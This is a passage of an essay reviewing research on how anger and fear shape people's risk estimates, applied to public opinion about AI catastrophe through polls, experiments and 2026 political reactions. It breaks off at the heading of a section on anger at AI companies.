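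But surveys of this kind can't show whether the emotion or the risk estimate came first. If anxious people see more risk in a war than angry people do, Lerner and Keltner would say that the emotions changed the estimates. It is just as possible that expecting heavy casualties made people anxious, while those who expected a quick victory had little to be anxious about and were free to be angry at the enemy. Political loyalty could also produce both the emotion and the estimate, if supporters of a president adopt both his anger and his confidence.

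In experiments, Alan Lambert, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, made people angry for reasons unrelated to politics, so their anger can't have come from their views about the war. In WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents*, he says this anger was enough to increase their support for military action, including under a hypothetical hawkish president. Anxiety had a somewhat negative effect.

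According to WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), Lambert and Fade Eadeh later reached the broader conclusion that anger makes people more conservative after threats such as terrorism. Psychologists had long assumed that fear caused this shift by making people want security, but Eadeh and Lambert found that earlier research had not measured emotion to check.

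Lambert's explanation is that anger is one of the few negative emotions that make people approach a problem instead of avoiding it. This is close to the idea that emotions work by preparing people to act. On that view, an angry voter may support a war because attacking feels right, while estimating the same number of casualties as a calm voter.

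## Experiments on anger, blame and confidence

Lerner and Keltner expect anger to lower people's estimates of how likely harms are, both for those with a culprit, such as terrorist attacks, and for those that usually have none, such as floods. On a rival account, anger makes harms with a culprit seem more likely. The disagreement matters for AI because people build AI systems, and their recklessness could cause a catastrophe.

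### Do angry people expect more angering events?

The rival account comes from *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, which David DeSteno, Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Derek Rucker published in 2000. Like Lerner and Keltner's similarly titled article from the same year, it challenges the valence view. DeSteno and colleagues ran four studies and concluded that an emotion raises likelihood estimates only for events that match it. Sad people gave higher estimates for saddening events, and angry people for angering ones.

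Suppose the pollster asks the angry driver how many people a dishonest garage will cheat this year and how many people will lose a parent. On the matching account, the driver's anger should raise the first estimate, because being cheated makes people angry, and should do little to the second. Lerner and Keltner would expect it to lower both. The two accounts disagree about anger in the following cases:

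| Kind of event | Matching account | Appraisal-tendency account |
|---|---|---|
| A harm caused by someone's dishonesty or recklessness | Anger raises the estimate | Anger lowers the estimate |
| A harm that is nobody's fault | Little or no change | Anger lowers the estimate |
| A good event | Little or no change | Anger raises the estimate |

The top row gives the best test, because the two accounts predict opposite results. The middle row is less useful if an experiment has no calm group. Both accounts predict that angry people will rate a rare disease as less likely than sad people will, either because anger lowers the estimate or because sadness raises it.

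Most of the evidence was not designed to separate the two accounts. Lerner and Keltner's list of causes of death included strokes, floods and brain cancer, which are usually nobody's fault, so the angrier students' lower estimates don't show what anger does when there is someone to blame. The bad events in Lu and colleagues' replication included being sued, getting divorced and being hurt in a car accident, which often involve someone to be angry with. Anger went with higher estimates for these events, as the matching account would predict. But people with short tempers may really be more likely to get divorced. A clearer test would sort the events by whether another person would be at fault, and check whether anger goes with pessimism only about the events where someone would be.

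The national terrorism experiment is the hardest evidence for the matching account to explain. Few events cause more anger than a terrorist attack, yet the anger group gave lower estimates than the fear group. A defender of the account could reply that an attack is also frightening, so fear should raise the estimate too, perhaps by more, and that losing sleep and screening the mail match fear much better than anger. That could explain the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why people who were already angry in September 2001 gave lower estimates in November.

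DeSteno and colleagues compared anger with sadness, not with fear, so their studies don't settle the matter either. A better experiment would ask each of three groups, angry, frightened and calm, about harms both with and without a culprit.

If the matching account is right, the effect of anger on estimates of AI risk should depend on how the question is worded. Anger should raise estimates of the chance that a company causes a disaster by ignoring its engineers' warnings, but have less effect on estimates of the chance that an AI system fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Most polls would ask only about "catastrophe" and leave respondents to imagine how it happens, so the effect of anger would depend partly on whether angry people imagine someone to blame.

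### Looking for a culprit

There is good evidence that anger and sadness affect how people judge the causes of events. *Beyond simple pessimism* (Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, 1993) compared angry people with sad ones. In one experiment, angry participants thought events caused by people were more likely, while sad participants thought this of events caused by circumstances. In another, participants judged an event whose cause was ambiguous, and the sad ones put more of the responsibility on circumstances. Small and colleagues note that the events were routine and hypothetical, such as missing a cab, and unrelated to the participants' emotions.

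People who have been made angry by imagining being wronged may still have the wrongdoer in mind when asked about the cause of something else, and this could affect their answers. But *All Negative Moods are Not equal* describes participants who only posed the outward expressions of anger or sadness, without any story about a wrongdoer. Those who posed anger still tended to expect future bad events to have human causes, which suggests that the emotion itself was responsible.

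Dacher Keltner later developed the appraisal-tendency framework with Lerner, and the 1993 results fit its general idea well. Anger involves seeing someone else as responsible, and the angry participants saw people as responsible for unrelated events. But this raises estimates of human-caused harms, while the framework's best-known prediction is that anger lowers risk estimates. The conflict is therefore partly within the theory, between anger's appraisal of control, which is itself ambiguous, and its appraisal of responsibility.

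The two predictions can both be true if anger changes what people think will cause a disaster more than it changes whether they expect one. Suppose a calm person puts the chance of some disaster at 10 percent and thinks recklessness and bad luck are equally likely causes, which makes 5 percent for each. When angry, the same person might put the total at 8 percent and think recklessness would be the cause three times out of four. Their estimate for a disaster caused by recklessness has risen to 6 percent, while their overall estimate has fallen. So a researcher who asks only about human-caused disasters and one who asks about all disasters could reach opposite conclusions about anger from the same people.

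*All Negative Moods are Not equal* describes an early study by Gallagher and Clore (1985) in which angry participants blamed a person more and rated bad life events as less likely, while frightened participants did the reverse. However, participants estimated the likelihood of other events, not how likely the person they blamed was to do harm.

### Blame after the September 11 attacks

Small and colleagues studied blame for a real event, the September 11 attacks, using what participants in the November 2001 survey wrote about their anger, fear or sadness. They looked for *causal attributions*, meaning statements about who or what caused the attacks. They removed all emotion words from the passages before giving the passages to five coders who did not know the hypotheses or each writer's group.

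| | Anger group (312 people) | Sadness group (334 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one cause | 73.1 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Named a person or group as a cause | 58.0 percent | 29.0 percent |
| Named a situation as a cause | 31.1 percent | 10.6 percent |
| Average length of answer | 48 words | 50 words |

Among the frightened participants, 36.6 percent named a cause, about the same share as among the sad ones. The answers were about equally long, so the angry participants didn't simply write more.

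This is a large difference, but it isn't clear that anger caused it. The coders were reading the same passages that the researchers used to induce the emotions. People asked what makes them angry about an attack will naturally mention the attackers, while people asked what makes them sad will naturally mention the dead. Someone calm might answer the two questions just as differently. So the result may reflect what people are angry about more than how anger affects later judgments. A stronger test would have asked everyone the same question about causes afterwards.

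The study had no neutral group, so sadness may also have reduced attributions instead of anger increasing them. The results differ from those of Keltner and colleagues in 1993, who found that angry people looked to human causes and sad people to circumstances. Here, the anger group named more causes of both types. Small and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because their participants felt integral emotion about a unique, real event, while the earlier participants felt incidental emotion and judged routine events.

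Terrorists made up 76 percent of the causes participants mentioned. The US government came next, at 7 percent, and lax security accounted for 4 percent. Almost everyone knew who had carried out the attacks, so anger had little room to change whom people blamed. It has much more room with AI, since a person could blame the developers, their investors, the government, foreign competitors or nobody in particular.

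The anger group was about twice as likely as the fear group to name a cause for the attacks, yet it gave lower estimates of the risk of terrorism. Thinking about who is to blame evidently doesn't always make people expect more harm. In November 2001 the United States was at war in Afghanistan, and an angry American could blame the terrorists while believing that the army was dealing with them.

### Confidence and mental shortcuts

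Anger might also affect risk estimates by making people more confident. In *Judgment Under Emotional Certainty and Uncertainty* (2001), Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton argued that emotions involving certainty, such as anger and disgust, make people feel confident about unrelated matters. They argued that confident people see less need to think carefully, so they rely more on *heuristics*, mental shortcuts such as trusting a speaker because of their credentials.

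In experiments reported by Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994) in *Negative affect and social perception*, angry people made more stereotyped judgments and relied more on superficial cues than sad people did.

But relying on shortcuts can either raise or lower risk estimates. One person's rule of thumb about AI might be that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong. Another's might be that a danger is probably real if well-known scientists are worried about it. If anger makes both people rely more on their rules, the first will give a lower estimate and the second a higher one. On this account, anger could increase disagreement about AI catastrophe without changing the average estimate.

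Inbar and Gilovich (2011) found in *Angry (or Disgusted), but Adjusting* that anger doesn't always make people think less. They studied how people estimate an unknown number by starting from a known one, called an *anchor*, and adjusting it, usually by too little. For example, when asked when the second European explorer after Columbus reached the West Indies, most people start from 1492 and move to a later date. If anger simply made people think less, angry people should adjust even less.

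In the first study, 113 students watched a frightening clip from *The Shining* or an angering one from *Cry Freedom*, then answered seven questions of this type. Inbar and Gilovich counted an answer only if the student knew the anchor and had thought of it. The angry students adjusted further than the frightened ones (d = 0.39, p = .04). On the Columbus question, the angry students moved about 26 years from 1492, compared with 14 for the frightened students.

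The result is not very solid by itself. The angry students adjusted further on only four of the seven questions, and there was no calm group for comparison. The angering clip also scared people. Their fear averaged 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 8, not far below the 4.62 average in the group that watched *The Shining*. A second study, with 84 people, does support the result. Disgust, another emotion that goes with certainty, led to more adjustment than sadness did (d = 0.66).

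Inbar and Gilovich's explanation is that people can be confident in what they are doing without being confident in the first answer they think of. An angry person feels sure about adjusting away from that answer and keeps adjusting. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how certain anyone felt. The extra adjustment made answers more accurate on most of the questions because people tend to adjust too little. On the Columbus question people already adjusted too far, so the angry students were further from the truth.

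If anger also makes people adjust further than fear does when they estimate probabilities, its effect would depend on where they start. Someone who starts from zero, because AI has never caused a catastrophe, might move up to 3 percent when afraid and 5 percent when angry. Someone who starts from "fifty-fifty" and moves down might stop at 20 percent when afraid and 15 percent when angry. Compared with fear, anger would raise the first estimate and lower the second, even if it didn't change how safe either person felt.

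This suggests another explanation for Lerner and Keltner's first study. If angry students adjusted further from the one figure they had, the yearly number of deaths in car accidents, they would have given lower estimates for rare causes of death such as floods, regardless of how they felt about danger. Inbar and Gilovich's second study counts against this explanation. In that study, emotion made no difference when the experimenter supplied the starting number, perhaps because people then disagree about which way to adjust. But the study compared disgust with sadness, so anger and fear might still differ.

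### What angry and frightened people look up

Laboratory participants usually answer immediately, but people with a real interest in a risk can read about it first. If angry and frightened people read different things, their estimates could diverge even after the emotion has faded.

Coan, Merolla and colleagues, in *Emotional Responses Shape the Substance of Information Seeking under Conditions of Threat*, tested this in 2011 with 303 volunteers from communities around three American universities. Some watched a mock news story about the threat of terrorism, then either wrote about how terrorism made them angry, wrote about how it made them afraid, or wrote nothing. Everyone then took part in a simulated presidential primary with six invented candidates. Headlines about the candidates moved down the screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. Reading one item meant missing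 others, so the first few clicks showed what mattered most to them.

The researchers expected angry people to look for aggressive responses to terrorism and frightened people to look for defensive ones. They used the candidates' positions on military intervention as the aggressive item and on the defence budget as the defensive one. The defensive item is debatable because a defence budget also pays for attacks, but 69 percent of a separate group of 100 people classed it as protecting against terrorism.

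The differences were in the expected direction but small. The angry group devoted 3.3 percentage points more of its first five clicks to military intervention than the frightened group did (p = .094), or one extra click for every six people. The frightened group devoted 2.3 points more to the defence budget (p = .065), or one extra click for every nine people. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The angry group clicked on military intervention reliably more often than a control group that had seen no news story, but the frightened group's interest in the defence budget did not clearly exceed the control group's.

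The results may be weak partly because the induction was weak. Only 46 percent of the anger group expressed anger in what they wrote, and 49 percent of the fear group expressed fear. Some said they had no fears about terrorism at all.

Coan and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Robin Nabi that concerned drunk driving, which makes it closer to the case of a reckless developer. Angry people were more interested in information about punishing drunk drivers, and frightened people were more interested in information about protection. The same pattern did not appear for gun violence. In a 2012 study of online advertisements, Timothy Ryan found that ads that provoked anger led more people to seek information than ads that provoked fear, but it made no difference whether the information offered matched the emotion.

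The experiments recorded only what people clicked on, so we can't tell from them how the reading would affect risk estimates. Someone who reads mostly about how to punish drunk drivers may come across many stories of fatal crashes and conclude that such crashes are common. They may instead learn that the police catch most offenders.

### Anger at the makers of a risky product

People get angry at a company for selling something dangerous only if they already believe the product is dangerous. We should therefore expect this anger to go with higher risk estimates, even if incidental anger, such as anger about a parking space, lowers them.

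A study of e-cigarettes fits this expectation. Sun, Wang and Jiang (2021), in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, showed health warnings to 333 young people in China, where manufacturers had advertised e-cigarettes as free of tar and helpful for giving up smoking. The warnings varied in how alarming they were and how much useful advice they gave. Participants rated how serious the harms were and their own likelihood of suffering them, then how much the warning had increased their fear, anxiety and anger. Alarming warnings that also gave good advice increased perceived threat, fear and anger. People who perceived more threat were also angrier and more motivated to protect themselves.

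Sun and colleagues interpret this as threat causing anger, the reverse of the direction Lerner and Keltner studied. That seems reasonable, but the design can't confirm it, because the warnings could have raised threat and anger separately. Participants also didn't say whom they were angry with. Some may have blamed the manufacturers for misleading them, and others may have been annoyed by the warning itself.

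In the terrorism survey, by contrast, people who were angrier about the attacks gave lower estimates, although their anger was also integral. The likely reason is that the attacks had already happened, so anger about them did not depend on any belief about the future. An American could be furious about them and still think another attack unlikely. But a young person angry about e-cigarettes has to believe that they do harm, and someone angry at AI companies about a possible catastrophe has to believe that AI could cause one.

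It would be hard to find out whether this anger has an effect of its own. A researcher could tell half the participants that a chemical company cheated its workers out of their pensions, which is infuriating but doesn't concern safety, and then ask everyone how likely an accident at its plant is. Higher estimates from the angry half wouldn't clearly support the matching account, because a company that cheats its workers may also neglect its safety valves, and a calm person could raise the estimate for that reason. Lower estimates would be much easier to interpret, because it is hard to see how learning that a company is dishonest could be a good reason to think its plant safer.

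## Surveys and experiments on feelings about AI

No published experiment seems to have made people afraid or angry about something unrelated to AI and then asked them how likely AI catastrophe is. Searches of a preprint archive and a medical database found none, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. For now, the claim that incidental fear raises estimates of AI catastrophe and incidental anger lowers them is a prediction extrapolated from other risks.

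The closest study, *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), induced an unrelated emotion by having participants spend five minutes reliving a real event that had made them afraid or happy. A virtual robot called Flobi asked them ten questions, and the system used their answers to calculate how inclined they were to take risks and to explain the result. The researchers wanted to know how well people understood and remembered the explanation, not how dangerous they thought AI was, and they had no angry group.

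This gap is less surprising given what researchers have studied. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do most of what people can do, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies. Nearly 60 percent of the works relied on surveys, and only 12.4 percent, or about 31 works, relied on survey experiments.

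What researchers do have is evidence about integral emotion, meaning how people feel about AI itself.

### Polls that name an emotion

Pollsters often ask how "concerned" people are about AI. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults how "concerned or worried" they were about various outcomes (*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). A person can be concerned because they think AI is dangerous, without feeling much about it. Someone furious about AI and someone frightened of it would probably both tick "very concerned", although Lerner and Keltner predict opposite effects for the two emotions.

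Gallup has asked young Americans about separate emotions about AI, including anger. *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted between 24 February and 4 March 2026 using a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling. According to the full report, *The AI Paradox* (2026), respondents said how far they agreed with statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me". Gallup compares their answers with those of nearly 3,500 people from the same generation, then aged 13 to 28, reported in *Voices of Gen Z* (2025).

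| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | Agreed in 2025 | Agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 41 percent | 42 percent |
| Angry | 22 percent | 31 percent |
| Excited | 36 percent | 22 percent |
| Hopeful | 27 percent | 18 percent |
| Curious | Not asked | 49 percent |

Anger rose by nine points while anxiety hardly changed. A poll that measured only concern could have missed the rise in anger or recorded it as a general worsening of mood.

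Feelings also varied a great deal with how often people used AI. Among people who never use it, 60 percent said it made them anxious and 59 percent said it made them angry. Among daily users, the figures were 28 and 18 percent. Gallup didn't publish how many people felt both, but the two figures for non-users add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of them must have felt both, and the true share is probably much higher.

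The rise in anger seems to have come mainly from people who use AI less than daily, because daily users' anger and anxiety were statistically similar to the year before. Gallup concludes that negative sentiment is rising even among frequent users, but its figures for daily users show a decline in excitement and hope rather than a rise in negative feelings.

Perceived risk rose along with anger. Among people with jobs, the share who said that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits rose from 37 to 48 percent. If anger about AI made AI seem less risky, we might have expected this share to fall. This is weak evidence, since the people who became angry may not be the ones who changed their minds about risk, and some people may have changed their answers because they saw fewer benefits, not more risk. Still, we should expect this rise if people get angry at a technology because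 they think it does harm.

The polls provide little evidence about the reasons for the anger. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) links it to worries about thinking skills and careers. Gallup says only that growing scepticism "may be related" to such worries. These worries are common, and 80% of the sample thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder. But Gallup asked about learning, school and work, not extinction, so we can't tell whether the angry respondents would consider catastrophe more or less likely than the rest would.

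### Studies that link feelings about AI to perceived risk

A survey testing the appraisal-tendency account on integral emotion would have to measure fear and anger about AI separately, along with respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and the analysis would have to include both emotions in one regression. In Lu and colleagues' replication, anger's link with optimism changed sign once fear was held constant. The same could happen with feelings about AI, because many of Gallup's non-users were both anxious and angry.

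None of the AI studies described here ran this regression, so there are no coefficients for fear and anger to compare with Lerner and Keltner's. The studies include only some of what the regression requires.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to study support for slowing or banning advanced AI. People who saw more risk and people who trusted the government were more likely to support both, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The regression didn't include emotion as a predictor, so it can't show whether people who want a ban are frightened, angry or neither.

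Other researchers use the name of an emotion for a belief. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) groups the strongest influences on fear of uncontrollable AI under "techno-anxiety", but one of them is how strongly people believe that AI spreads false information. Among those who strongly believed this, the model estimated a 55.8 percent probability of fearing that AI is uncontrollable. This shows that people who expect one harm from AI often expect another, which could be true even of someone who feels no anxiety.

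*Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* has the opposite mixture. It measures perceived threat, a judgment, with five items adapted partly from a scale of AI anxiety. A sample item describes the student as "concerned" about unforeseen negative consequences. If a questionnaire measures threat with questions about anxiety, anxious people will score high on threat whether or not their anxiety has affected any judgment.

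*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), an experiment on automated driving, came closer to separating the emotions by measuring hostility and anxiety on separate scales. The researchers gave about 70 people different information about how risky a self-driving car was, then presented scenarios in which the car did or didn't make errors. The errors made people think the car was much riskier, but by that point the information made no reliable difference. However, the researchers didn't manipulate the emotions, and they were mainly interested in trust. We can also infer little about anger at a technology that might one day kill everyone from hostility towards a car that has just made a mistake.

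### Questions about extinction, control and predictability

Surveys that do ask about extinction have their own wording problems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports an American survey series in which 47.9 percent of participants agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Their agreement doesn't show how probable they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent might agree because that is alarmingly high for the end of humanity, or disagree because it is well under half. An emotion could therefore change how readily people call a danger "likely" without changing how probable they think it is.

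In the same survey, 57.2 percent of respondents agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a questionnaire that measures certainty by asking how predictable the consequences of AI are for society. It also asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether it needs regulation. The questions about control and certainty that a test of the appraisal-tendency account would need therefore already exist. Adding two items on fear and anger would let researchers check whether people who are angry about AI see it as more controllable, or simply as controlled by people they don't trust.

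### Headlines about extinction

Experiments that present arguments for catastrophe can show how beliefs respond to them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

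The study tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. It did not consistently distract them, and participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Headlines about existential risk did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, which is the more useful result for understanding how catastrophe arguments affect risk judgments.

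| Rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm | Effect of existential headlines | p value after correction for many tests |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, scale from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below .01 |
| Study 3, scale from 1 to 5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| Study 3, scale from 1 to 10 | +0.31 | .25 |

The effect is modest. A rise of 0.25 is about 6 percent of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, and a rise of 0.31 is about 3 percent of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. The second rise was no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

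"Capability" is also an imperfect risk estimate, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could easily wipe out humanity but expects governments to prevent it has no obvious way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added a separate question about likelihood within ten years. For existential harm, though, the article's text reports the headlines' effect only on capability.

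The headlines were frightening as well as informative, and an appraisal-tendency theorist might suspect that fear caused some of their effect. The second study measured "feelings toward AI", but the article doesn't report the results. Hoes and Gilardi made their data public, so someone could check whether the existential headlines changed those feelings, although a general question about feelings may not distinguish fear from anger.

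Ratings of AI's immediate harms give indirect evidence on whether fear drove the effect of the AI headlines. If it did, these ratings should have risen too, because in Johnson and Tversky's newspaper experiments a sad story raised estimates even for unrelated risks. In Study 1 they appeared to rise, by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In Study 3 the rise was 0.12, which was not significant after correction, and on the ten-point scale there was no clear effect. So the effect on other risks was smaller and less reliable than the newspaper experiments would suggest. Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous, because readers who learn that AI may escape human control have some reason to think it could also spread misinformation.

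### Does the thought of extinction put people off?

Some campaigners think frightening people about extinction backfires. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential.

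One proposed explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A person who reads that AI may kill everyone would therefore feel threatened and dismiss the message. This would seriously complicate the appraisal-tendency account, because fear would make some people think the danger *less* likely.

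Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a strong version of this idea, since people who read existential headlines shifted their views towards the message on average. But the two sets of results are compatible, because Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in what moves people to act. A person could accept that extinction is a little more likely, decide that nothing can be done about it, and go back to worrying about their children's phones. The message test and the headline experiments may differ in the same way as risk choices and risk estimates.

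### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked for something much closer to a probability of catastrophe. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

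Members of the audience answered an anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. They also rated their confidence in that answer and said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

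Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, while the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median's apparent 20-point jump is partly due to the width of the ranges. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, but the group is too small to support conclusions about experts. The audience was also unusual to begin with. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent.

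The survey had no question about emotion, so it can't show whether the audience was frightened, angry or merely convinced. The study also had no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. In addition, 40 people who filled in the first survey could not be matched to a second.

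Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident (ρ = .29, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order). Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs. It also fits poorly with the idea that the talk raised estimates only by frightening people, since fear is supposed to make the world seem less certain. Anger is supposed to make it seem more certain, but Lerner and Keltner would expect anger to lower the estimates.

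This argument is weak. Confidence in an answer is different from certainty about events, and a person could leave the lecture completely confident that nobody can predict what AI will do. The fear could also have been real but had less effect on confidence than the arguments did. A better study would ask the same questions, along with separate ones about fear and anger, of people who had heard Soares, people who had heard an equally good speaker dismiss the danger, and people who had heard a talk about something else. Feelings can raise or lower an audience's estimates, and a speaker who mocks the idea of AI catastrophe may be relying on feelings as much as one who warns of it.

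### Women, men and concern about AI

Many surveys find that women are more concerned about AI than men. In the terrorism survey, differences in fear and anger appeared to explain most of a similar gap, so the same may be true for AI.

Whether women and men differ in their feelings about AI depends on what they are asked. Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, surveyed 335 mostly Italian adults. Women averaged 4.00 on a seven-point scale of AI anxiety, and men 3.52. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* also reports higher anxiety among women, by 0.37 standard deviations. But in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which covered 1,151 people and nine kinds of anxiety, men were more anxious about losing their jobs to AI and about interacting with it. Women scored higher on fear of a "cybernetic revolt", the dimension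 closest to AI catastrophe, but only by 0.15 points (3.10 against 2.95), or about 0.12 standard deviations.

None of these results shows that anxiety explains why women are more concerned. Russo and colleagues instead tested whether the link between anxiety and attitudes towards AI differs by gender. Anxiety was associated with less positive attitudes in both sexes, and more strongly in men (a slope of −0.27, against −0.13 for women). They measured positive attitudes with items such as interest in using AI in daily life, so a person could score low without believing that AI will kill people.

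Russo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gender gap in attitudes anxiety could explain. Women averaged 0.43 points lower than men on positive attitudes and 0.48 points higher on anxiety. If anxiety caused the attitudes, and women were only as anxious as men, the attitude gap should shrink by between 0.06 (0.48 × 0.13) and 0.13 points (0.48 × 0.27), or roughly 15 to 30 percent. That is far below the 60 to 80 percent that Lerner and colleagues reported for terrorism. The comparison is loose because the outcomes differ, the slopes (0.13 and 0.27) are already adjusted for AI use and knowledge, and Russo and colleagues did not measure anger.

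Other factors might also explain the gender difference. The women in this sample had used AI less than the men and said they knew less about it, and people who use AI tend to feel better about it. Palm and colleagues also mention women's lower participation in engineering and in AI companies, and worries about discrimination by AI systems. A woman may be more anxious because she expects an AI system to treat her unfairly. If so, removing the anxiety would not remove her concern about unfair treatment.

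### Which comes first?

Even if a future survey finds that people who are afraid of AI give higher estimates of catastrophe, the estimates may have caused the fear. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) argues that people first judge AI to be a threat and then feel fear, so its scale measures perceived threat but not fear.

Russo and colleagues used anxiety about AI to predict attitudes toward it. *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, a study of nursing students, used attitudes to predict anxiety and found them the strongest predictor, with a standardised weight of .67. That figure needs some caution because the results table gives an average of 25.7 on a subscale with a stated maximum of 25. Neither analysis is wrong, but when people report their anxiety and attitudes at the same time, a regression can use either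 one to predict the other, so it can't show which influences which.

A general outlook could also produce both the feeling and the estimate. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) used Pew Research Center data to sort 5,255 American adults into four groups by how they saw the risks of AI. The more alarmed a group was about AI, the more serious its members thought speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were in their own communities. Hardly anyone's view of drunk drivers can depend on their view of AI, so something broader must affect both. Rafe and colleagues think it is a worldview that makes some people see danger in many places. Trait fear or a habit of choosing the top of every scale would produce the same pattern. Any of these could make fear of AI correlate with estimates of catastrophe even if neither affected the other.

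Random assignment rules out general outlook as an explanation, but it is less helpful for telling whether belief or emotion came first when the treatment is an argument about AI. Reading five headlines about extinction gives someone new reasons both to think it likely and to be afraid, and either could raise their estimate. An unrelated frightening film would make them afraid without giving them a reason to think extinction likely.

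## Anger in the public debate over AI catastrophe

Surveys mostly measure how people feel about AI itself, but people also get angry with each other over it. Some are angry with those who warn of catastrophe, some with the companies that build AI, and some with critics who dismiss the warnings as hype or a distraction from present harms. Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that anger lowers people's risk estimates in all three cases.

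Public statements can show what people blame each other for, but they can't be used to test this prediction because they don't show how anger affected anyone's estimate. A politician may sound angry because it wins support, and a furious person may write a measured letter. Nobody has recorded what probability of catastrophe these people would have given in a calmer moment.

### Anger at people who warn

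In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic said that its race with OpenAI, a rival developer, might produce AI capable of wiping out humanity before the decade is over. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports that President Trump responded on 13 September by telling journalists that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen".

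The next day Trump went further, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accusing Democrats of stoking the panic, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season.

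Trump's statements combine hostile language with a very low estimate of the risk, as the theory would predict. But someone who already thinks a catastrophe won't happen has good reason to find the warnings irritating, so the low estimate could just as well have caused the hostility. Trump also argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China, and anyone who believes that has a reason to attack the warnings strongly, whether or not they are angry.

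The theory's prediction is clearest when the anger has nothing to do with whether the warning is true. Suppose a campaigner keeps a woman awake all night by shouting about extinction under her window. Although the campaigner is talking about AI, the woman's anger is close to incidental because it is about the noise, which is no evidence about AI. If the anger leaves her with a sense of certainty and control the next morning, she should give a pollster a lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe than she would have given after a good night's sleep.

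A more serious complaint of the same kind is that apocalyptic talk about AI, including by AI executives, may be worsening political violence. Abrams (2026) argues this in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Abrams reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. If such talk does worsen violence, people have good reason to be angry with those who talk this way, but that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because even a true warning can incite violence.

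According to the matching account, anger makes infuriating events seem more likely. If so, the same woman will give a higher estimate than usual for a catastrophe caused by a reckless company, but about her usual estimate for one that nobody could have foreseen.

### Anger at AI companies

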